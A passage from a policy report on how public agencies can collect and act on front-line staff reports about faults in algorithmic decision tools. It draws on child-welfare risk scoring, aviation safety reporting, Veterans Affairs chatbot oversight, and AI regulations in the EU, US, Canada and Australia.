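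The owner still has to send a useful reply. If the software malfunctioned, someone should repair it. It may have worked as designed and still given a poor result, because the design counts absent parents. If the score is reasonable, the reply should explain why. An objection to the design, such as the one Centrelink's staff raised about Robodebt, should go to whoever has the power to change it, who should also have to answer by a deadline.

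Leaders will probably be most reluctant to give up control over when a tool is suspended, and with good reason. The trial in Larimer County found that a risk score reduced children's injuries, so switching off such a tool after every complaint could do harm. A narrower power would address much of this concern. The owner could remove the high-risk default for ten days but leave the score visible with a warning. A senior official would then have to restore the default or extend the suspension in writing. The owner should not be someone whose budget depends on the tool's savings.

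An open log also creates some risk that staff will manipulate the score, a concern that led Allegheny to tell its staff little about the model. The agency could publish the problem and the finding without revealing exactly how much each field staff fill in affects the score.

### Ten ideas for the AFST's screen

Allegheny's staff have given some idea of what they would want on the screen. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten design ideas with 12 of the 13 workers from their field study. They brought three ideas to the first visit and developed the other seven from what they heard there. Some workers had to return to their jobs before seeing all ten, so the numbers differ from row to row.

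| Idea | What the worker would get | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Factors the tool did and did not consider | The main influences on the score, beside relevant facts the tool could not use | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Factors the worker may have missed | A prompt when the worker's view differs greatly from the score | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Type of risk | A question about whether worker and tool assess the same risk | Not rated; all 5 thought the risks differed |
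| Questions and answers | A tool that could answer questions about its scores | Not rated; 4 workers suggested questions |
| Control over inputs | A way to add or remove people and facts and see the new score | 8 of 8 expected it to help |
| Uncertainty range | A curve showing the spread of possible scores | Mixed |
| Unusual cases | A warning that a case differs from most past ones, with reasons | Mixed, but warmer than for the range |
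| Similar past cases | The outcomes of the three most similar referrals | 6 of 9 found it at least somewhat useful |
| Feedback on decisions | A worker's past decisions and what happened afterwards | 4 of 6 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Measuring decisions | A proposed way to judge whether decisions were good | Not rated; 3 workers suggested improvements |

Control over inputs was the only idea that everyone who rated it expected to help. The researchers had meant it partly to help staff learn how the score worked, but staff also wanted to correct the score by removing dead relatives and others with no part in the child's life. One supervisor wanted to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since become "a productive citizen".

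Two call screeners at first doubted that they knew enough to make such changes, or feared that their own bias would influence the changes. Both changed their minds after seeing a sketch, and suggested showing the supervisor the original score beside the adjusted one. A supervisor proposed a text box where workers would have to justify each change. With those safeguards, an adjustment would also be a good error report, because it would identify the disputed record and show how much it affected the score. But unless the agency collected and studied the adjustments, staff would just be correcting scores one family at a time.

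Seeing what a score was based on would also help workers notice missing data. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had been treated in another county. The AFST lacked those records and gave a low score, but staff screened the case in anyway. With a list of the data sources used for that child, the screener could have reported the gap precisely.

Staff disagreed about receiving feedback on their past decisions. One screener wanted to turn it into a friendly contest. Another screener and a supervisor feared that managers would take over the system and use it to judge them, even though the researchers had asked everyone to imagine that the feedback was confidential. Their fear was reasonable, given the monthly meetings about overrides. An agency should therefore keep error reports separate from performance reviews, and it may need to show staff that it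 does so before they believe it.

These numbers are small and come from one office, and staff were reacting to sketches rather than a working tool. Kawakami and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on algorithms more, even when the algorithms were badly wrong. The county has good reason to prototype a feature that eight people expected to help, but it would still need to test whether the feature improved decisions.

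### Experiments on adjustable algorithms

In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), their later paper, tested whether people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts of students' test scores and could choose between their own forecasts and a model's. More of them chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and their accuracy improved as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

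This last result is useful to an agency but a little worrying, because it suggests that a small amount of control may be enough to make staff accept a tool, even a bad one. A worker who can move a score from 19 to 18 may feel better about it even though the father's records still count against the child.

Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated part of this work with online participants in 2023 and only partly confirmed it. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose its training method, but choosing its input factors did not have this effect. That seems to count against the idea that Allegheny's staff liked best. But those participants chose factors for a whole model, whereas a screener would remove one irrelevant person from one family's case.

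None of these experiments can settle the question for child protection. Participants forecast numbers that the researchers could check, the model they used was usually more accurate than they were, and a bad forecast harmed nobody else. A call screener may know something about the family that is missing from the model's data. The studies also measured whether people would use the algorithm, but a public agency needs staff to reject it when it is wrong.

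### How pilots report mistakes

The best-known system for getting people to report problems without fear is in aviation, and it began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

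The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, helps to fund it, but NASA runs it because NASA does not discipline pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can telephone the reporter with questions. They combine reports of the same event and remove anything that could identify the reporter. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission and destroys the original report.

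If a pilot inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits help answer the complaint that a non-punitive system lets people escape the consequences of anything they confess.

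ASRS cannot correct a problem itself, so its analysts send an alert to someone who can. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and puts selected reports in a public database, so pilots can learn from other people's mistakes.

NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented. The evidence that it works is mainly corrections like the one in Los Angeles and people's continued willingness to report. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. That is good evidence of trust, though the protection from fines must also attract some reports.

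Public agencies usually lack several of the conditions that make error reporting by pilots possible. A caseworker's error report normally goes to the employer that chose the tool rather than to an outside body. The employer can promise not to punish the caseworker, but it cannot bind a professional regulator or a court. Pilots also have a personal interest in safe flights, whereas a wrong risk score harms a family rather than the screener.

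Confidentiality is also harder in a small office, where removing a screener's name achieves little if everyone knows who took the call. NASA can destroy the original report once it has extracted the lesson, but an analyst repairing a risk score needs to see the actual case. As a workable compromise, an analyst outside the management line could see the case number and the reporter's name, while managers see only a summary of the problem. Several counties with similar tools could share that analyst and a common log. Each county would then hear about faults in the others' tools, a kind of shared warning that airlines lacked in 1974.

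### No mention of AI in the Veterans Affairs safety reports

Health care has adopted similar reporting systems, but a system designed for other hazards can miss AI hazards entirely. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its health staff use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. A clinician pastes in clinical details and asks for a draft note or summary, which may end up in the patient's record.

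The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) is the part of the department that provides care. In January 2026, a review by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found no formal mechanism at VHA to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, and warned that this "precludes a feedback loop" (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

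VA staff report errors and near misses to the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. Inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none, according to VA OIG's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026). The system had no category for AI. The National Center for Patient Safety, part of VHA, had asked in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

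The chatbots may still have made errors. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That study did not test the VA's chatbots, so their error rate is unknown, but staff were using them for clinical work. Of 135 chatbot instructions that staff had shared in an internal app, the inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

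Staff also discussed the tools on the department's online forum, "VA GPT feedback & discussion", which had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies over 90 days. The inspectors treat this as a sign of the chatbots' popularity and do not report how many posts described errors. Still, the forum was busy while the safety record was empty, which suggests that staff may have had somewhere to discuss problems but nobody turning those discussions into reports.

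The department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. They wanted staff to get the tools quickly, and one described a policy to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Clinicians with too much paperwork may well have welcomed this. But a clinician can catch only the errors in their own drafts, so someone must collect reports from all the hospitals to see a pattern across them.

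The VA was already more careful with a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which required testing before use, continued monitoring and feedback from users. The department now plans to expand the scribe gradually (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). Most of the clinical instructions that staff had shared for the chatbots were for much the same job, so the difference in treatment is hard to justify.

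After the January memo, the National Center for Patient Safety planned to add an AI category and teach staff to report AI-related events. This should help, but a nurse who finds a false statement in a colleague's note may not know that a chatbot wrote it, because the VA cannot identify AI-written records afterwards. A single category would also be too broad for a department with 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The form should include a field for the tool involved, and the software should label its drafts so that staff can fill it in.

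The VA accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for each. Its planned guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of the chatbots. Penalties may deter reckless use, but they also give a clinician who used a chatbot wrongly a reason to hide the resulting error. The inspectors cite guidance from two health-care bodies that calls for "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events, meaning that reports don't reveal who made them. The VA could keep penalties and still encourage reporting by waiving the penalty, as aviation does, when someone promptly reports an inadvertent mistake.

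Fear of reporting is already a problem in at least one part of the department, and adding a category to a form will not reduce it. VA OIG's *All Reports* includes a recommendation that a facility's director reduce employees' fear of retaliation and strengthen their confidence in reporting patient safety concerns.

The plan also shows why the work should be assigned to a post rather than a particular person. The under secretary who signed the department's response resigned effective 6 July, according to *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a small news blog. The department's chief technology and AI officer had announced a departure in March. A successor can still meet the April deadline if the duty passes to them with the job.

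### Support from managers

A channel also depends on what managers do with staff reports. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) makes recommendations to agencies that use AI in public benefits. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, published it with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. The two groups drew on research, a workshop and experience of challenging harmful systems.

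Front-line staff should have ways to give feedback, and more senior staff should have the time, money and independent technical advice to act on it. If a tool regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, the agency should have the tool corrected rather than expect caseworkers to adjust every case. Agencies should tell staff about known bugs and common failures. They should also record when and why staff override a tool, and investigate if the override rate suddenly drops. This would help keep managers from assuming that a tool works well because staff have stopped objecting to it.

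Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend having a way to return quickly to a process run entirely by people. Without one, the power to suspend a tool is of little use. If an agency cannot oversee its system in time and decisions are late, it should consider presuming that applicants qualify. This makes sense for many benefits, where a delay can leave someone without food or care. It would not work for a child-abuse hotline, where investigating every family and ignoring every call are both unsafe.

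Most of this advice is sensible, but it has not been tested. The paper acknowledges that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight suit public benefits or what training staff need. Like Robodebt's Recommendation 13.2, it also sets no deadline for answering staff, who could still wait years for a reply.

### Volume, bias and cost

An easy reporting button could produce more reports than anyone can read. ASRS handles this by keeping a basic classification of every report but choosing only some for full analysis. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. An agency could group reports by suspected cause and investigate each group together. But it should also check a few isolated reports, because the first sign of a serious fault may come from one person.

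The form has to be short. NASA estimates that a report takes half an hour to complete, which may be fine for a pilot after landing but is far too long for a call screener. Letting the software fill in most of the form would save staff time and give the analyst better information.

Some reports will be biased or self-serving. A screener may object to high scores because investigations create work for colleagues, or because the tool exposes a weakness in the screener's own judgement. Foster-care staff in Wisconsin had good reasons to want higher payments, but that did not make every high score accurate. The owner should treat a report as a reason to check, and compare the disputed cases with similar cases that nobody reported.

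A worker's bias against a tool is a poor reason to ignore their reports altogether. Someone who hates the tool may be the first to notice a real fault, and an analyst can usually check whether a record is missing without judging the worker's motives.

Cost is a stronger objection, especially for a small agency. NASA's *Supporting Statement* puts the cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year for ASRS and about the same for a similar railway system. NASA expects up to 126,000 aviation reports and 4,000 railway reports a year, or about $24 and $750 per report. The aviation figure is low partly because airlines have already collected most of the reports and only forward them. A county with a few hundred reports a year would pay far more per report if it built its own independent body, which is another reason for counties to share one.

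A large agency should be able to afford a feedback channel. If Australia's aged-care assessors reported 1% of 200,000 assessments a year and each report took an hour to check, the work would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. Repairs and specialist advice would cost extra. Even if the total were ten times higher, the cost would be small compared with the assessment contracts, which are worth A$1.5 billion over five years.

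### How to tell whether a channel works

The number of reports is a poor measure by itself. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting programme for smaller aviation operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer and that winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, but also that fewer people may have been taking part. A public agency faces the same uncertainty when its error reports fall.

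An agency could learn more by testing the channel. For example, trainers could give staff 20 practice cases with known faults, using invented families. If staff notice 12 of the faults but report only three, the agency has a reporting problem. If they notice only three and report all three, they need better information on the screen. Staff should know that such tests happen, or they may see them as a trap.

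The agency should publish the median time to reply to staff reports about the tool, the share of reports that led to a change, and the reasons for refusing the rest. A high refusal rate might mean that staff misunderstand the tool, or that the tool's owner is defending it. An outside reviewer could reopen a random sample of refusals to find out which. The agency should also ask staff anonymously whether they expect a useful answer, and check whether people who have reported once report again. If most never do, fast replies are weak evidence that the channel works.

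The measures that matter most to the public are how long a fault takes to fix after it is first reported and how many people it affects in that time. Fixing the tool doesn't help those people unless someone reviews their cases. The record of changes should therefore show how many past decisions the agency reopened and how many it corrected.

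## Rules that require agencies to inform and listen to staff

An agency can choose whether to set up and maintain a good channel for staff feedback, unless a law or binding policy requires it to listen. The European Union's AI law covers public authorities as well as companies. Federal agencies in the United States, Canada and Australia are subject to administrative policies, which each government enforces against itself. These rules mainly protect the public. They benefit front-line workers mostly by requiring that someone be competent to operate or supervise a tool.

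### Which tools and workers the rules cover

At least one of these rules would not have covered Robodebt. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to American federal agencies in April 2025, defines AI to exclude systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, which is such a rule, and Australia's aged-care algorithm also applies fixed rules. The EU's AI Act probably excludes these tools too, because Article 3(1) covers software that "infers" how to produce its output (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

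Canada's definition is wider. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any tool that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client (clause 5.1 of the 2023 text), and it explicitly includes rules-based systems. The wider definition is better because a tool can do great harm whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data. The Secretariat planned to publish a revised directive in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, so some details may have changed.

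The American and Canadian rules apply only to federal institutions. M-25-21 covers a benefits officer at a federal agency but not Allegheny's call screeners, who work for a county. The AI Act covers public authorities at every level, which it calls "deployers" when they use a system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits but do not expressly include those used for child-protection screening.

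Most of the European duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Article 113). The stated reason was that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. A system already in use on that date comes under the act only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless (Article 111(2)). A benefits office that keeps using the same tool could therefore go without these duties until August 2030.

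### Training and information

Nearly all the rules provide for training. M-25-21 requires it to be periodic and specific to the tool, so that operators can interpret the output and act on it (section 4(b)(iv)). The Canadian directive goes further and requires training in a system's "design, function, and implementation", so that employees can review, explain and oversee it (6.3.7). Allegheny's policy of telling staff little about the AFST would be hard to reconcile with the Canadian requirement.

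Canadian staff receive more training when a system has a greater impact. The responsible official first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At level I, where the effects are small and brief, the directive requires no training. Staff get documentation at level II and courses at level III. At level IV, where the effects may be irreversible, staff take recurring courses and the institution must verify that they have completed them.

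The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's policy for the responsible use of AI in the Australian government also made staff training mandatory from December 2025. The first version, in 2024, had only strongly recommended it. The change should help staff at Services Australia. It helps aged-care assessors less, because most of them work for contractors and a tool that applies fixed rules may not count as AI. The policy gives front-line workers no power to override a tool, and agencies that ignore the policy face no fines.

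The EU has weakened its general training duty. Article 4 used to require employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have had to support its development without guaranteeing any particular level. Legislators worried about the cost to small firms, but the change also applies to large public agencies. The change matters because Article 4 covers all AI systems and already applies, while the stronger duty to train the people who oversee high-risk systems does not yet apply.

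Staff may also want to know about a tool before it arrives. Under Article 26(7), quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must tell workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that the workers "will be subject to" it. This clearly fits software that ranks employees or assigns their shifts. It fits a caseworker less well, because the family is subject to the risk score and the caseworker only reads it. The Commission's summary on the same page describes a broader duty to notify staff if a system "is used in the workplace", but the summary is not legally binding. A union could argue for the broader reading, and an agency could avoid the argument by telling everyone.

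### Authority to override

The AI Act is the most explicit of these rules about the power to override a tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people who oversee it "disregard, override or reverse" its output (Article 14(4)(d)) and stop it safely (14(4)(e)). Article 26(2) requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An outright ban on overrides, like the one in Australian aged care, would be hard to defend under these articles if they applied to the tool.

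But the power belongs to the overseer, who may not be the front-line worker. Article 26(3) leaves the agency free to organise its own staff. An agency could make one manager in a regional office the overseer of a benefits system and give the officers who meet applicants no power to change a result. The manager would see far fewer files than the officers, and would probably rely on them to point out the ones that looked wrong.

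Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may help someone who trusts a score out of habit, but it would do less for the Allegheny supervisors who felt pressure to keep overrides low. An agency that wants overseers to use their authority also has to address that pressure.

M-25-21 is vaguer. It requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for high-impact uses (4(b)(v)), but does not specify who may override what. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV (6.3.11 and Appendix C), but this wording does not ensure that the person can change the result. An Australian assessment delegate, for example,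 formally makes the final decision about an older person's care but may not change the classification. A rule that requires a human decision therefore also needs to allow the person to depart from the tool's output.

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which the governor signed in December 2024, allowed state agencies to automate benefit decisions only with "meaningful human review" by people who understood the system's limits and had authority to change its result. Amendments in early 2025 appear to have replaced most of these requirements with an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of automated tools for employment decisions, while keeping some protection for state employees' jobs. Connecticut's 2023 law similarly requires the state to list its AI systems. It also requires the state to assess them for discrimination,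 which may protect the public but gives caseworkers no say.

### Consultation and reports of faults

M-25-21 comes closest to requiring agencies to listen to the people who use a tool. Under section 4(b)(vii), agencies must, "where appropriate", give "end users and the public" a way to comment on high-impact AI during its design, development and use. Suggested methods include watching people use the system. Agencies must then use the comments in their decisions about the AI. The memorandum does not define end users, but an employee who reads the output every day is an obvious example.

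This gives staff only a little influence over improvement. The memorandum sets no deadline for a reply and does not require an agency to explain why it rejected a suggestion. Small, time-limited pilots have to apply the minimum practices only "where practicable", and the pilot is often when front-line workers first see a tool. Staff also have no guaranteed seat on an agency's AI governance board. Its required members represent areas such as IT, budget and legal counsel, and officials from the office that runs the programme join "when relevant".

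Federal staff who use language models gained another way to report problems in 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March to create a process for users to report outputs that violate two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A Veterans Affairs clinician whose chatbot invents a symptom could reasonably report a violation of "truth-seeking". An accurate summary that leaves out the most important fact would be harder to classify as a violation. Vendors must also accept feedback about violations, although a general inbox is enough. The memorandum requires agencies to write contracts they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, which gives them some leverage. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

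The AI Act gives a worker's error report more legal weight but doesn't give the worker a right to a reply. Suppose a benefits officer shows that a high-risk tool regularly misreads part-time earnings and cuts off people who qualify. If this gives the agency reason to think the tool threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires the agency to suspend the tool and to tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay. The agency must also normally keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)), which would help an analyst trace the fault. But managers decide whether the officer's evidence is strong enough. If a manager ignores it, the officer's best protection is a dated, written report that a regulator could later ask to see.

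Canada's directive does not require agencies to consult the staff who will use the system. The responsible official must consult lawyers from the concept stage (6.3.10) and, for systems at level II or above, arrange a review by at least one outside expert (6.3.5), such as an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. These experts may well find statistical faults that a benefits officer would miss, but they do not use the system every day.

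European staff may have consultation rights under other laws. According to the European Commission's *Recital 92* page, the AI Act leaves in place existing duties to inform and consult workers, including those in a 2002 directive. That directive covers organisations that carry out an economic activity, so it may not cover ministry staff. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets countries adopt laws and collective agreements more favourable to workers.

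The table summarises what staff get from the three rules with the most specific duties.

| Duty | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Support for AI literacy (Article 4); trained overseers (26(2)) | Periodic and specific to the tool (4(b)(iv)) | From level II, increasing with impact (6.3.7) |
| Authority to override | Yes, for the assigned overseers (14(4)(d), 26(2)) | General duty of human oversight (4(b)(v)) | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV (6.3.11) |
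| Consultation of staff | Depends on other laws | A way for end users to comment, where appropriate (4(b)(vii)) | None; outside experts only (6.3.5) |
| Reports of faults | The agency must report serious risks and suspend the tool (26(5)) | Through end-user feedback | No separate channel for staff |
| Enforcement | National authorities | OMB and the agencies themselves | Treasury Board |
| Influence over use | Strong for overseers, once the duties apply | Depends on the agency | Some, at levels III and IV |
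| Influence over improvement | Indirect | Weak | None |

### Who checks that agencies comply

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others. Several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not published an updated inventory.

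Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying tools as not high-impact, which removes the duties to train operators and take their feedback. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot tools at one laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may have been right, since a tool that files documents may not determine anyone's rights, but an agency can make them without outside approval. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, although FedScoop found that agencies had hardly used this power. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary.

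In Canada, the Treasury Board can impose consequences on institutions and individuals that break the directive, and it must approve level IV systems before they operate. This is a stronger check than an agency's own approval, but the Treasury Board is also part of the government.

European regulators will be more independent of the agencies they supervise. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (Article 99(1)), but it also decides how far to fine public bodies. A fine on a welfare office comes out of public money. An order to suspend a faulty tool would probably do more for staff and claimants than a fine.

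### Protection for staff who report a tool

None of these rules on government AI replaces a whistleblower law, which protects employees from reprisal when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Such laws work best when a tool is illegal or dangerous, and may not protect staff who think a tool is merely inaccurate or predicts the wrong thing.

The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. A nurse who reports that a chatbot repeatedly lists drug allergies that patients don't have would have a strong claim to protection. The act generally does not protect disagreement with a policy, such as an employee's argument that a lawful risk score should predict immediate danger instead of removal within two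 years.

County employees depend on state law for protection. Pennsylvania's whistleblower law covers Allegheny's staff if they report waste or a more than technical violation of a law or code of conduct. Complaints about truancy scores would probably not qualify. The Constitution adds little protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A supervisor who includes criticism in a required override note is probably speaking as part of the job.

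The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to providing a feedback channel. It covers breaches of the AI Act, and organisations required to run an internal reporting channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. No other rule discussed here sets such a deadline for answering staff. Employees can also report to an outside authority, and DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches. But workers can report only breaches of duties already in force, and most duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

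A whistleblower law may not be enough to protect staff, even when the tool they criticise is unlawful. Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act was in force throughout Robodebt, but it did not prevent Ms Smith's formal caution at Centrelink, whether or not her warning about false debts qualified for protection. An employee can challenge a reprisal afterwards, but by then colleagues may have decided to keep quiet. Agencies could reduce this problem by protecting all good-faith error reports, so that caseworkers need not work out whether a bad score amounts to maladministration before mentioning it.

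### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because they follow bad advice from the algorithms, override good advice and often cannot tell the two apart. The policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected, because human oversight is supposed to be a safeguard.

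The second problem is that front-line workers take the blame for bad decisions, even though they choose neither the software nor how much time they have to check it. If a caseworker follows a faulty tool, the agency can point out that a person made the decision. If the caseworker overrides a correct result and someone is hurt, the agency can point out that the score was right. British social workers are already in a similar position, because they are responsible for AI-written notes but only the supplier can prevent errors in them.

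Many people outside universities also worry that human oversight gives false reassurance. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist named Walter, who says too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once a person looks over the output.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. This would change more than another clause about awareness of bias would, because an agency that could not show that its overseers caught errors would have to redesign the oversight or give up the tool.

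Evidence from child welfare helps answer his first criticism. Allegheny's screeners did not blindly follow faulty scores, and Larimer County's teams did better for children when they had a score to consult. These staff had real discretion and information besides the score. An overseer who sees only the tool's output, or has only a minute to approve it, would probably do much worse. The answer therefore depends on these conditions, which an agency can test, for example with practice cases.

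Green's second criticism is harder to answer. As with the AFST's software fault, staff who handle individual cases well may help keep a faulty tool in use. Oversight rules mostly give workers influence over how a tool is used. Unless the rules also give them influence over how it is improved, staff become responsible for catching the same error repeatedly. An agency that relies on human oversight should therefore have to investigate the errors its overseers find. Article 26(5) of the AI Act partly requires this, but only for serious risks.

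Requiring proof before adoption could also force a county with a useful tool to wait for a trial it cannot afford, while staff keep making worse decisions without the tool. A limited trial with close monitoring would be a reasonable compromise, provided leaders are willing to abandon the tool if the results are poor.

### Rules that staff have not heard of

All these duties assume that an agency knows which tools its staff use, but this assumption is weak for generative AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, the November 2026 survey of public employees, shows how far individual use exceeds adoption by organisations.

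| Region | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The gap may partly reflect employees not knowing what their organisation has adopted, but at 46 percentage points in the EU, it is too large to dismiss easily. A caseworker who opens a personal chatbot account to summarise a family's file has complete control over whether to use the chatbot, but almost no protection if something goes wrong. The agency may have no contract, training course or feedback button for it. It may not even be clear that the agency is a deployer under the AI Act, which covers systems that a body uses "under its authority".

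Few respondents knew of the existing rules. The British government published its generative AI framework in January 2024, but 14 months later only 8% of British respondents had heard of it. A quarter of EU respondents knew of the AI Act. Front-line workers knew less about such guidelines than other staff, and supervisors knew more than the people they supervised.

Even these figures may be too high. Nine per cent of American respondents said they knew the British framework, slightly more than in Britain, so some people probably ticked names that sounded familiar. The survey took place in March 2025, a few weeks before OMB issued M-25-21, so it cannot show how many federal employees know about their right to comment on high-impact AI. The survey asked about well-known national and international guidelines, and a worker might know the office's own rules without recognising any of those. Still,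 more than half of respondents said there was too little guidance.

Staff will not use a feedback process they have never heard of. The survey recommends spreading guidance through supervisors and induction courses, and attaching it to the tools that staff use. Supervisors are a sensible choice for explaining the rules, but they should not be the only route for complaints because they may want staff to accept the tool. An agency could show on the tool's own screen who may override the output, where to report a fault and how soon to expect an answer. It could then ask a sample of staff each year whether they know these three things, and publish the result with its AI inventory.

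## Collective bargaining and staff representation

A worker may know where to report a fault and still not find it worthwhile. Suppose a fault in a tool adds two hours of checking a month for each of an office's 40 workers. One worker spends 30 hours collecting examples and arguing with managers, and the agency fixes the fault. Over the next year, the office saves 960 hours, but that worker saves only 24, fewer than they spent, and may also have annoyed a manager. Each worker would be better off if a colleague objected instead, so perhaps nobody does. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

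A union can spread the work and risk of reporting problems with a tool among its members. Its representative can collect examples from all 40 workers and present them without naming anyone, and members' dues can pay for the time. Managers at Centrelink took Ms Smith off debt cases after she warned about Robodebt, but they could not easily have done that to a whole office. A union does not guarantee success, however, since Centrelink's staff had one throughout Robodebt.

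### Notice, consultation, bargaining over effects and co-decision

How much a union can achieve depends on the employer's obligations to it. In a hypothetical example, a county wants to lower the score at which its risk tool makes investigation the default.

| Arrangement | What the county must do | If the union objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union before the change | The county goes ahead |
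| Consultation | Ask for the union's views and consider them | The county goes ahead, perhaps with changes |
| Bargaining over effects | Negotiate about the consequences for staff, such as workload and training | The two sides argue about those consequences, but the county still sets the threshold |
| Co-decision | Get the agreement of staff or their representatives | The county cannot go ahead unless an agreed procedure settles the dispute in its favour |

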